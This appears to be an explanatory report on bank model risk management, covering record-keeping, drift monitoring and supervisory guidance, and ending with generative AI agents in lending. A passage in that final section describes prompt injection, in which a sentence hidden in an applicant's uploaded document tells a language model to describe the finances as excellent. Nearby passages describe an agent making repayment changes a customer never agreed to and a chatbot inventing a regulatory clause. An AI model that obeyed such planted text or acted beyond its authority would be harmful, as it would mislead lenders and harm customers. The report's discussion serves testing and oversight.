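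A reader who disagrees with a score can check whether a different score would change the tier. A lower opacity score, for example, would not, because of the bank's rule for highly material models.

The full document should also explain why the committee rejected other options, such as halving the lending instead of recalibrating. If a committee member or validator disagreed with the decision, the document should include their reasons, because the bank will want to know what evidence they had if they turn out to be right.

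People should add to the record rather than overwrite it. If the owner changes "3.0%" to "3.6%" after the recalibration and deletes the old figure, nobody can later see that the original model was wrong, or by how much.

### Vague and precise entries

The written record must state which test the validators ran, on which loans, and what standard they applied. A summary such as "performance acceptable" would omit these details. The standard matters because the loan model's error of 20% exceeds the board's limit for tier 1 but would be acceptable in tier 3.

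Validators also couldn't compare later results with the entry. If they find in 2027 that 20% more borrowers default than the model predicts, they need to know whether the recalibration failed or never happened. From the table, they can divide 720 by 600 to get the original error, see that the committee required a correction, and check whether anyone made it.

An entry in any field of the record can be too vague or incomplete to be useful. A stated purpose of "retail lending" would cover seven-year loans, which the validators never tested. The condition "monitor closely" doesn't specify what to measure or when to act. JPMorgan's action plans in 2012 had no completion dates, so the work was never officially overdue.

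A precise record can be short. If a 20% error appears only on page 140 of a validation report, the bank has documented it, but the committee may never read it.

### Data, code, seed and tuning history

A validator can recreate a scorecard's results with a calculator and a list of its points. To recreate the loan model, the validator has to train it again, which requires the same data, code and random seed. The Bank of England's documentation principle does not name these items, but a bank can hardly pass the replication test without them. In February 2022, a forum of experts set up by the Bank and the FCA also stressed the origin of data, continuing documentation and versioning, according to the law-journal article *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector*.

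The data version matters because banks keep correcting their databases. Suppose the developers trained the loan model on 180,000 loans, of which 5,400 had defaulted. Six months later, the collections team finds 270 defaults that staff had recorded as repaid. Anyone who runs the same query now gets a default rate of 3.15% instead of 3.0%, and a slightly different model. The bank can avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the training data. It can also store a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file and that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single record. Because the copy contains personal data, the bank needs to limit who can see it. It also needs to justify how long it keeps the copy, since UK law does not let it keep personal data for longer than necessary.

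The code includes the programs that prepare the data and train the model, and the software libraries they rely on. If a new release of a library handles missing values differently, the same programs will produce a different model.

Even with the same seed, results can differ slightly when many processors run in parallel, because they may add rounded numbers in a different order. The development file should therefore state how close a replica has to be to the original, for example that 99.9% of predictions should match to within 0.01 percentage points.

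The final settings are enough to rebuild the model, but only the tuning history shows how the developers chose it. Suppose they tried 200 equally good versions, and luck gave the test AUROCs a standard deviation of 0.003. The best version would then typically score about 0.008 above the average. A validator who sees only the best version's score cannot correct for this luck. The history should give the number of versions, the settings and inputs of each, and which loans the developers used to compare them. It also provides evidence that the developers looked for less discriminatory versions, such as the one without postcode.

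If a model retrains itself every month, the bank needs to record this information for each new version, and record which version decided each application. Suppose an applicant refused in March complains in November. The model has changed eight times by then, and the current version might accept the same person. To explain the original decision, the bank needs the March version, the inputs it received and the score it produced. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping a system's logs, but British customers can usually take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event. A bank that keeps its logs for only the minimum period could therefore be unable to answer a later complaint.

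### Named owners and the FCA's examples

A real record for the loan model would give people's names as well as their job titles. The Bank of England expects banks to document the owner, users and developers of every model, and makes the owner accountable for keeping the inventory entry accurate. If the entry gives the owner as "the lending department", nobody in particular has to act when defaults pass the 10% trigger. Comparing the inventory with the staff list every few months would catch names that have gone out of date.

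The FCA has found problems of this kind in firms' use of AI. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and the schemes in which it helps firms to test AI. The failings include weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expect it to respond through supervision and enforcement.

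In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins says the FCA's examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules, without creating new ones, in three areas: governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones. It advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and to be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

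For the loan model, most of that evidence would come from the record in the table. The record contains the least information about how customers are treated. It includes the approval ratio but nothing about whether the stated reasons for refusals are accurate, or how the model treats people whose income has dropped because of illness. A bank that keeps its record only for prudential supervisors could easily leave out such questions, since the answers may have little effect on its losses.

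### The dispute over prescriptive guidance

Supervisors disagree about how specific to be about what the written record must contain. The Federal Reserve and the other American agencies defend their looser approach by citing 15 years of supervisory experience and feedback from industry. They argue that practices that work at one bank may be inappropriate and ineffective at another with different risks. For example, a list of required documents that suits a bank with 500 models could waste time at a bank with five.

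Supporters of a lighter approach also object that supervisors had come to focus too much on paperwork. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in 2025 that examiners had concentrated on process at the expense of core financial risks. In principles published that November, the Federal Reserve told examiners not to focus excessively on procedures and documentation that pose no material risk to a bank's safety and soundness. A month earlier, the OCC had told community banks that its model risk guidance did not require them to validate models every year. This clarification suggests that some banks had made annual validation routine even though the guidance was flexible.

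In a speech that November, Michael Barr, also a Federal Reserve governor at the time, warned that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before risks build up. Barr was talking about bank supervision in general, but his argument applies to records. Under SR 26-2, an examiner cannot criticise a bank merely for never writing down the reasons for its ratings, and may be unable to show that the practice is unsafe until the bank has lost money.

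Another objection is that flexible guidance leaves banks unsure what to do. The clearest evidence comes from Britain. Latham & Watkins reports in LawFuel that firms welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI-specific rules, but found it hard to work out how the existing rules apply to new uses. A parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that, even after the October examples, the FCA has explained little about what it expects. An American bank that has to decide what counts as "sufficient information" is in a similar position. It might write too little, or it might document everything in case an examiner asks, which would produce the paperwork that the agencies wanted to reduce.

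JPMorgan's reviewers documented the faults in its value-at-risk model before they approved it, and this did not prevent the losses. But a rule that no approval takes effect until every condition has a completion date would have taken almost no effort and might have exposed the unfinished work.

It seems best for supervisors to require a few facts about each model and let banks decide the record's length and format. If someone who knows a model can fill in OSFI's seventeen items in two hours, a bank with 200 models needs 400 hours, or about 11 weeks of one person's time. Writing a full development file for every model, at 20 working days each, would take one person about 18 years. An American bank could adopt OSFI's list without waiting for its supervisors to require it, and add a field for the reasons behind each rating.

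## Repeating the assessment after deployment

The committee approved the loan model on 18 December 2026 and required the next review by 17 December 2027. Until then, the bank has to find out whether the model still works and whether the risk is still the one the committee accepted.

Repeating the assessment after deployment takes three activities. Monitoring shows whether the model's performance is within the bank's limits. In revalidation, validators check whether their earlier findings still hold. In reassessment, the bank repeats the model risk assessment, so it also checks whether it now relies more on the model and whether the model still belongs in its tier.

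### A model that passes monitoring but belongs in a higher tier

The example bank also uses a simple scorecard to issue £70 million of car loans a year. In the bank's scoring scheme, the scorecard gets 3 for purpose, because it determines who gets credit, and 1 for each of the other four factors. The average is 1.4, which puts the scorecard in tier 3.

A year later, car lending has doubled to £140 million. The scorecard predicted that 2.0% of borrowers would default, and 2.0% did, so the monitoring report shows no problems. But the exposure score has risen to 2, which raises the average of the exposure and purpose scores to 2.5. Under the bank's rule for highly material models, the scorecard moves straight to tier 1. An error of one percentage point would now cost £840,000 a year instead of £420,000.

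The jump of two tiers is partly due to where the boundaries between scoring bands fall, since lending of £101 million would have had the same effect. The bank could prepare for such a jump by starting some of the extra validation when a portfolio gets close to a boundary.

A new use can have the same effect as growth. Suppose the marketing department uses a model to predict which customers will respond to a loan advertisement, and monitors the response rate. If the lending department starts using the model's predictions to pre-approve loans, the purpose score rises from 1 to 3. The response rate may stay excellent, but people who badly need money may be likely both to respond and to default.

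Under the Bank of England's principles, validators reassess a model's tier at each revalidation, but a tier 3 scorecard might not be revalidated for years. Growth in lending should therefore also trigger a reassessment.

Poor monitoring results do not always change a model's tier. If the loan model underpredicts defaults again, the bank has more residual risk to deal with, but the model is already in tier 1 and stays there.

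### Events that should trigger a new look

OSFI asks institutions to update risk ratings regularly and after trigger events, such as a fall in performance or a material change in a model's use, data or infrastructure. It lists similar events that should prompt an independent review. The table gives examples for the bank's lending models.

| Trigger | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Breached threshold | Defaults are 15% above the prediction | Whether chance, the economy or the model explains the gap |
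| New data | Developers add account statements to the inputs | Whether earlier test results still apply |
| New product | A loan with no repayments in the first year | Whether a one-year default rate means anything for it |
| Changed use | Managers use the score to set credit card limits | The tier and the prohibited uses |
| Changed law | Applicants gain a right to a human review of refusals | Whether staff can explain and overturn a decision |
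| Supplier's update | A credit bureau releases a new version of its score | Whether old and new values agree for the same people |
| Accumulated small changes | Six software fixes, each altering 1% of decisions | The difference from the version the committee approved |

Most of these triggers work only if someone reports the change. Software can check a performance threshold automatically, but the bank has to define it carefully. The committee asked for an early review if defaults exceed the prediction by more than 10%, but did not specify how many loans to compare.

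After recalibration, the loan model predicts a default rate of 3.6%, or 180 defaults among the 5,000 loans the bank makes in a month. Even if that rate is exactly right and borrowers default independently, there is about an 8% chance of more than 198 defaults, which is 10% above the prediction. A monthly check with that threshold would therefore raise a false alarm about once a year. Under the same assumptions, chance would almost never push defaults 10% above the prediction over a full year's 60,000 loans.

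*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for a measure of ranking. The bank treats a breach as confirmed only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the threshold. If the interval straddles the threshold, the bank monitors more often. If the bank applied this rule to one month of loans, it would confirm a breach only at about 227 defaults, 26% more than predicted. That seems slow for a tier 1 model. The bank could start investigating at 10% and reserve more serious steps, such as suspending the model, for a confirmed breach.

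Banks should also make someone responsible for acting when a threshold is breached. Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, *Model Risk Benchmarking*, found that even some large lenders with strong validation before deployment escalated breaches ad hoc afterwards. OSFI expects contingency plans for models that deteriorate, fail or become unavailable. For the loan model, the obvious fallback is the simple scorecard that validators built for comparison, provided the bank maintains it.

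### Different applicants or different behaviour

Drift is a change after deployment in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the outcome. Either change can occur without the other. If x is an applicant's characteristics and y is default, the first is a change in P(x), the mix of applicants, and the second is a change in P(y | x), the chance that a given kind of applicant defaults.

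If an advertising campaign attracts more applicants with high debts, a model that has correctly learned how risky such people are will predict more defaults, and more will occur. The bank's expected loss rises, but the model's predictions remain accurate. If instead the applicants look the same as before but rents have risen sharply, a tenant with a given income and debts has less money left for repayments than a similar tenant had two years ago. The model still predicts the same risk of default, which is now too low.

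Borrowers can also change the relation on purpose. In interviews with Kenyan lenders for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), one participant explained that customers had realised that using their accounts more would raise their credit limits. Account activity had been a sign of a healthy income, but customers could now produce it at will, so the lender added other criteria, including an affordability check.

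*A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) tested models' one-year predictions of default on American mortgages for every year from 2008 to 2022. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, stayed high during the financial crisis around 2008 but fell considerably for every model in 2020 before recovering. The paper's explanation is that lockdowns caused people to default for different reasons than in normal times or in the earlier crisis.

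A model can rank loans well in a crisis and still predict the wrong default rates. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) used about a million loans from Fannie Mae, a company that buys American mortgages from lenders. Within 24 months, 1.3% of the loans from 2004 had defaulted, as had 9.8% of those from 2007 and 0.4% of those from 2010. A model that kept predicting the 2004 rate would have greatly underestimated defaults on the 2007 loans.

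### The population stability index

Banks commonly look for changes in the mix of applicants with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the model's scores into bands and compares each band's share of applicants now with its share when developers built the model:

PSI = Σ (now − then) × ln(now ÷ then)

The sum runs over all bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. In this example, each of five bands originally held 20% of applicants.

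| Score band | Share then | Share now | Difference | ln(now ÷ then) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Total | | | | | 0.135 |

No product can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. About half of the total comes from band 5, whose share has halved. Band 1's share rose by as much as band 5's fell, but it adds less to the total because it changed by a smaller ratio.

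By convention, a bank need not act on a value below 0.10, should investigate a value from 0.10 to 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model if the value is above 0.25. The bank in this example should therefore investigate.

The index does not show whether applicants have become safer or riskier. Suppose the same shift occurs among the loan model's borrowers, whose five bands have predicted default rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.4%, 4.2% and 9.6% after recalibration. The PSI is 0.135 whether band 1 is the safest or the riskiest, but the average predicted rate falls from 3.6% to 2.55% in the first case and rises to 4.65% in the second.

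A more serious limitation is that the PSI doesn't take defaults into account. If every band still holds 20% of borrowers but defaults rise by half in each, the PSI is zero, even though the overall default rate rises from 3.6% to 5.4% and the bank loses nearly £6.5 million a year more than the model predicts. The PSI can also miss changes in the inputs that cancel out, as when incomes and debts both rise and the scores stay the same. Analysts can detect these changes by calculating a similar index for each input.

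### Where the thresholds come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. Lewis did not derive them from a statistical test or from the size of shift that would harm a lender. The PSI is a symmetrical version of an older measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is also called relative entropy, and Glasserman and Xu used it to search for a worst-case model.

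The thresholds therefore don't depend on sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several cases and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25, the level at which the bank would have to consider rebuilding its model.

| Applicants in sample | No real change, 5 bands | No real change, 10 bands | Moderate change, 5 bands | Moderate change, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
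| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 applicants in ten bands, nearly a quarter of the samples gave a false alarm, because each band held only about five people. With 500 applicants, the index almost never reached 0.25 despite a real change. This second result is less serious than it looks, because the researchers defined a moderate change as a true value of 0.10, which customarily calls for investigation rather than a new model.

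An analyst can allow for sample size by multiplying the PSI by the number of applicants. If nothing has changed and the sample is reasonably large, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With five bands, it would then exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. A PSI of 0.135 gives 6.8 for 50 applicants, which could easily be due to chance, but 677 for 5,000 applicants, which is too large to be.

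Large samples create the opposite problem, because a test can detect changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) recommends choosing a tolerance instead, and making it smaller when the bank stands to lose more from an inaccurate scorecard. Potgieter and colleagues express the tolerance as the largest acceptable shift in any one band, and a bank can convert that shift into money. The default rates for the loan model's five bands add up to 18%. If no band's share moves by more than five percentage points, the average predicted default rate cannot move by more than 0.05 × 18%, or 0.9 points, which is worth about £3.2 million a year.

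This would be a better basis for a trigger than 0.10 or 0.25. The old thresholds are still useful for quickly checking many models at once, as long as nobody treats a value of 0.09 as proof that nothing is wrong.

### Waiting for defaults

The bank needs loan outcomes to detect a change in how borrowers repay, and these take a year to observe. If the bank launches the loan model on 1 February 2027, even the first borrowers will have had their loans for only ten and a half months when the review is due in December, so the reviewers will not have a complete one-year result for any loan the model approved.

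The bank can still apply the model to loans from 2026, whose results arrive during 2027. But those loans include few borrowers with a recent missed payment, the group for which the bank has the least evidence.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended "early warning" measures for models with long forecast horizons, starting very soon after launch. Some information is available at once, including the mix of scores and the number of decisions that underwriters override, and data on missed first payments arrive within weeks. If staff often overrule a model, or improve its results by doing so, the model probably needs revision.

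Early defaults can also give a provisional answer. Suppose that in the past 35% of first-year defaults occurred within six months. The model predicts that 180 of the 5,000 loans made in February 2027 will default within a year, so about 63 should have defaulted by August. If 90 have, the gap is more than three standard errors. If those 90 are again 35% of the first-year total, the full-year default rate would be about 5.1%, compared with the predicted 3.6%.

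Borrowers may also be defaulting sooner but not more often. For example, a new collections policy might lead staff to record a default after two missed payments instead of three. The agencies therefore said that early measures should not replace a comparison over the full period. But the bank can tighten the limit on borrowers with a recent missed payment without waiting for certainty.

### Evidence on drift in credit models

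In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on 134,804 loans that the American online lender LendingClub made in 2013, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. They fixed their tests and thresholds before looking at the results.

The models ranked borrowers as well as before. For boosted trees, the AUROC was 0.652 on held-back loans from 2013 and 0.659 on those from 2016. But the recorded default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the loans into ten equal groups by predicted risk and averaged the gaps between predicted and actual default rates. The average gap in 2016 was 7 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

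Raising all the predictions by a single adjustment to match the 2016 default rate cut the gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. New models trained on 2016 loans had AUROCs only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than the old ones. Recalibration therefore achieved most of the possible improvement, although a bank could not have made this adjustment in 2016 because the year's default rate was not yet known.

The researchers also artificially changed some outcomes to see what their method would miss. Only the largest change, which altered 9.2% of outcomes, produced a clear response, and only for one of the three types of model. Smaller changes in the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default could have gone unnoticed.

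Part of the rise in defaults may not be real, because the dataset leaves out loans that were still running when it was compiled. Suppose that of 1,000 recent loans, 100 have defaulted, 300 have been repaid early and 600 are still running. The default rate among the finished loans is 25%, but if the other 600 are all repaid, the true rate is 10%. Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how far this affected the 2016 figure, because the data do not include the length of each loan or the date of the last update. A bank makes the same mistake if it calculates default rates from closed accounts only.

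If recalibrating a model is often sufficient, a bank could save money by not retraining its models every year. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared several policies on 1.35 million loans over nine yearly test periods, from 2010 to 2018. One policy was to retrain every year on the previous three years of loans. Another was to do nothing when the inputs had hardly changed, recalibrate after a moderate change if calibration was poor, and retrain only after a severe change.

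The selective policy cost about 73% less than yearly retraining, assuming that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. Performance also varied less from year to year, but the selective policy ranked borrowers slightly worse.

The estimated saving is probably too high. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds for a severe or moderate change after seeing all nine years, but a bank would have to choose them in advance. Their policies also relied on the previous year's outcomes, which a bank would not fully know by January, because someone who borrows in December has had no time to default. The study is good evidence that yearly retraining can be wasteful, but a bank should not copy its thresholds.

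### Finding the cause of a decline in ranking

When a model's ranking gets worse, the bank has to find out why before it chooses a remedy. Wang, a model validator at Citigroup who writes in a personal capacity, suggests considering explanations in a fixed order and ruling out the simpler ones first: chance, a different mix of products or sales channels, different applicants within each product or channel, and finally a change in how the model's inputs relate to default.

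The measure here is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For each possible cutoff, an analyst calculates the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who score below it. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, so a higher value means the model separates the groups better.

Suppose the loan model's KS falls from 0.40 to 0.34, a 15% decline against the bank's limit of 10%. Over the same period, the share of borrowers from price-comparison websites has doubled from 20% to 40%, which should have prompted a review by itself because the committee set a trigger at 30%. To remove the effect of the new mix, validators recalculate the old KS, counting each website borrower twice and every other borrower 0.75 times. If the result is 0.36, the like-for-like decline is only 5.6%. The change in channel then explains most of the decline, so the bank could set a separate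 cutoff for website applicants or monitor them separately.

If the decline had still been above 10%, validators would have reweighted the old borrowers again to match the incomes, debts and other inputs of the new ones. Any large decline left after that would have suggested that the relation between the inputs and default had changed, and the bank might have needed a new model.

This order of work keeps validators from rebuilding a model because of a marketing campaign. But they stop investigating as soon as the unexplained part falls below the limit, so a real decline of 5.6% could go unexamined and grow. The method also covers only ranking, so validators using it in the LendingClub study would have found nothing to explain.

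### Models that retrain themselves

A model that is automatically retrained on new loans still needs to be reassessed, because it adapts slowly to a sudden change. The newest loan with a known one-year outcome is already a year old, and a model that retrains every month on three years of such loans replaces only about one thirty-sixth of its data each time.

Small changes also accumulate when a model is retrained repeatedly. Suppose the bank requires a new validation when more than 3% of decisions change, and each monthly version differs from the previous one in 1% of decisions. No single update would require validation, but after a year up to 12% of decisions could differ from those of the model the committee approved. The bank should therefore compare each version with the approved model as well as with the previous one.

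The Bank of England expects banks to compare a model's old and new outputs after any material change. This also applies to "dynamic models", its term for models that can change on their own, for example by recalculating their settings. Banks are expected to make the comparison for these models even when the material change results from small changes over time.

For the loan model, this would mean keeping a frozen copy of the approved version and scoring every application with both the copy and the retrained model. Once the outcomes are known, the bank can see whether a year of retraining has made the predictions better or worse. The bank can also switch back to the frozen copy if a new version goes wrong.

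OSFI expects banks to have processes for what it calls autonomous re-parametrization and for the greater potential for drift in machine learning models, but it leaves the method to them. SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies, does not discuss self-adjusting models separately, but it includes the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates. None of these texts forbids automatic retraining. For a tier 1 lending model, though, the bank seems to gain little from letting new versions go live without a person's approval, since a monthly sign-off is a short delay when the data are already a year old.

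### How often supervisors expect a review

Supervisors have moved away from fixed dates. The table compares their expectations.

| Guidance | How often | What the frequency depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 (withdrawn) | Review of each model at least once a year; full validation at a fixed interval as good practice | More frequent reviews if warranted |
| OCC, 2025, for community banks | No annual validation required | The bank's reasonable judgement of its own risks |
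| Federal Reserve and other agencies, 2026 | No interval | Purpose, method, model changes, data limits and practical constraints |
| Bank of England, 2023 | Continuing monitoring and regular revalidation, with no set interval | The model's tier |
| OSFI, from May 2027 | Scheduled reviews, with no set interval, and reviews after certain events | The model's risk rating |

Under the 2011 guidance, the annual reviewer had to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. The reviewer could simply confirm the earlier work. Full validation was a separate and much larger task.

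The OCC explained in its 2025 clarification that some people had read "fixed interval" as annual and concluded that banks had to validate every model fully each year. Even small, simple banks had carried out these annual validations, or had set up their own modelling teams in case a supplier's model failed. The clarification covers banks with up to $30 billion in assets. The OCC promised not to criticise these banks solely for how often or how thoroughly they validate models, provided that their choice was reasonable.

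In Britain, revalidation is typically less detailed than the original validation. The Bank of England expects validators to decide whether their earlier findings still stand, need updating, or require new tests. It also expects someone independent to review the monitoring reports, which the model's owner may have produced. Canada's OSFI is the most explicit about reassessment, because the risk rating also determines when the bank next rates the model.

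### Validators' workload

Banks have a strong practical reason to vary how often they revalidate models. According to *Model Risk Benchmarking*, some banks' teams manage only 25 to 74 models, while one very large American bank has between 2,500 and 4,999. If a full validation takes 20 working days, validating 3,000 models every year would require more than 270 people. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, Risk.net reports complaints that scarce staff spend their time validating models of limited importance.

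The ProSight Financial Association surveyed institutions before SR 26-2 appeared, so its figures reflect practice under the old American guidance (ProSight, 2026). More than 75% of institutions reviewed their tier 1 models every year, and about three in four fully validated them at least every two years. More than half also reviewed their lower-tier models every year. About 30% did not validate their lowest-risk models at all, and ProSight thinks this share may grow under the new guidance.

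In the survey, 82% of respondents said that an annual review could lead to a new finding, and 68% said that reviews sometimes led to a new validation. 40% would stop using a model if the problem was severe enough, until someone had fixed it. Banks of all sizes reported having too few staff. The respondents work in model risk management and have some interest in saying so, but their complaint matches Risk.net's.

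Cutting back on full validation of minor models is a sensible response, but it would be a mistake to drop the short annual review as well. Triggers work only when someone notices and reports a change, and the people who expand a model's use may not know to report it. If the example bank spent an hour a year on each of its 200 models, asking the owner what the model is for, how much depends on it and what has changed, the work would take one person between five and six weeks. In the car loan example, the review would reveal that lending had doubled, because the scorecard's owner would have to report it.

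## Generative AI and AI agents

The loan model predicts one thing, and the bank can see within a year or so whether it was right. Banks now also use AI systems that write text and take actions, and model risk assessment is less suited to them.

A language model is a machine learning model trained on a huge collection of text to predict which words come next. By repeating that prediction, it can write a letter, answer a question or produce computer code. In the AI agents discussed here, software connects the language model to other systems so that the model can also look up an account or change a record.

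### Three uses of one language model

Suppose the example bank pays an outside supplier for access to a language model and uses it for three jobs.

The smallest case is a monthly internal memo about car loans. The model drafts it from the lending department's figures, and an analyst corrects the draft. If the draft says that lending rose by 10% when it doubled, the analyst will probably notice. If the analyst misses the error, someone can send a correction.

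Underwriters also use the model to summarise the files of 6,000 doubtful loan applications a year, worth £60 million. Suppose 2% of the summaries, or 120, leave out something that would have led to a refusal, such as a large debt to another lender. If underwriters open the full file and catch the omission in a quarter of those cases, the bank makes 90 loans it would otherwise have refused. If 20% of these borrowers default, at a cost of £6,000 each, the bank loses £108,000, before counting the interest it earns.

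Finally, an agent chats with customers in financial difficulty and can change their repayment plans. The bank has 4,000 such customers, who owe an average of £2,000 each at 1% interest a month. Suppose a customer asks for lower payments for a few months, but the agent spreads the debt over four years instead of two. The monthly payment falls from £94 to £53, but the customer pays about £270 more in interest, so the bank profits from the mistake, as in the payment-holiday example.

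### Assumptions that fail

Validators check a model for a stated purpose, but a language model can serve many purposes. Xiao (2026), in *The do-it-all machine*, reports that banks are hurrying to understand the risks of such systems. For example, an underwriter who uses a language model to summarise files could add "and say whether we should lend" to the request. The bank would then be using the model for credit decisions, even though no developer had changed the software and the model inventory still listed it as a summarising tool.

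A bank can check a default model's predictions against actual defaults, but a loan file has no single correct summary to compare with a generative model's. Validators could ask experienced underwriters to list the important facts in 300 files, then count how many of those facts the summaries omit and how many facts they invent. If the files contain 3,000 important facts and the summaries omit 45, the omission rate is 1.5%, which the bank can monitor. But underwriters may disagree about which facts are important, and the bank can't use later defaults to resolve the disagreement, because most borrowers repay whether or not the summary was accurate.

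Invented statements can also be hard to spot. In a hypothetical example from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, a compliance chatbot generates a false claim that a type of transaction is exempt from anti-money-laundering reports, and cites a clause that does not exist. Because the wrong answer is as fluent as a correct one, an employee has to look up the clause to find the mistake, and may not do so if many previous answers were right.

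A validator normally tests a fixed version of a model, but the supplier of a language model may replace it every few months, and bank staff can change its behaviour by rewording the instructions. Many systems also choose words partly at random, so the same file can produce a different summary each time. If the model omits an applicant's second loan from one summary in ten, a validator who runs the test once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Running each test several times gives a more accurate result but costs more.

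As with other supplier models, the bank has little access to the development data, and a generative model's training text would be too large to inspect anyway. Public documents make poor test material because the model may have been trained on them. The bank's own past loan files are better, provided the supplier has never received them.

An applicant who lies about income can change the loan model's prediction but not its task, because the bank can keep data separate from instructions. A language model receives both as text. If an applicant hides a sentence in an uploaded document telling the model to describe the finances as excellent, the model might do so. Validators therefore have to test for deliberate attacks as well as honest mistakes.

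The repayment agent also breaks the assumption that a person reads the output and then acts. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, points out that the American definition of a model refers to estimates, whereas agents produce actions. It argues that accuracy tests cannot show whether an action is "authorized, reversible and bounded". The vendor has an interest in saying banks need new tools, but the distinction is sound. The agent could estimate perfectly what a customer can afford and still make a change the customer never agreed to.

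Testing can limit this risk but cannot rule it out. If validators run 300 simulated conversations and the agent makes no unauthorised changes, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or 40 of the 4,000 customers.

Other parts of the assessment carry over more easily. The bank can still name an owner, write down permitted uses and ask an auditor to check the process, as Roval AI also accepts.

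### The exclusion from SR 26-2

The American agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC. If the example bank were American, the guidance would cover its loan model but none of its three uses of the language model.

The agencies also said they would issue a separate request for information about model risk management for AI, including generative and agentic AI, as *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports. Regulators use such requests to gather evidence from the public before deciding on guidance. Orrick (2026) reported that the agencies had not yet issued the request as of mid-May 2026 and that the responses might shape future supervisory expectations.

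The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said on 1 May that the new guidance, SR 26-2, applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Bowman expects other risk management and governance practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI. Banks therefore still have to control these systems, but the guidance does not cover how to do so.

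Opinions differ on how serious that gap is. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, agrees that applying the old framework rigidly to language models had slowed their careful use. But it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it, while examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge these systems. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more confident that examiners already have some suitable tools.

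The agencies' reason justifies not prescribing particular tests, which could be out of date within a year. It is a less convincing reason to exclude the systems entirely, since novelty usually makes a system riskier. Even a new technology needs an owner, a stated purpose and a limit on what it may do. A bank relying on SR 26-2 alone could spend weeks validating an old scorecard and have no guidance on an agent that changes customers' debts.

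The boundary is also awkward in practice, because a model outside the guidance can supply inputs to one within it. Suppose a language model estimates applicants' income from their account statements, and a loan model uses the estimates. The guidance covers the loan model and treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its inherent risk. An assessor therefore has to examine the language model's errors, such as overstated incomes, at least as far as they affect the loan model.

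### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, is a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The OCC took the term "super intelligence", or SI, from a recent executive order and uses it for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers ordinary AI tools and does not imply a system more intelligent than people.

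The framework has sixteen components, from data governance and privacy to testing and internal audit, grouped under six headings. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the OCC's model risk principles already cover other AI. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, had a human review and approve it, and plans to update it regularly.

A bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a use of AI by those consequences, by how much of the decision or action it hands to the system (the transfer of agency), and by the degree of human oversight. The OCC contrasts this with classifying by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

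This example also shows a gap in SR 26-2, whose definition of a model can exclude a rules-based agent no matter how much money it can move. An examiner using the November framework would still have reason to look closely at the agent.

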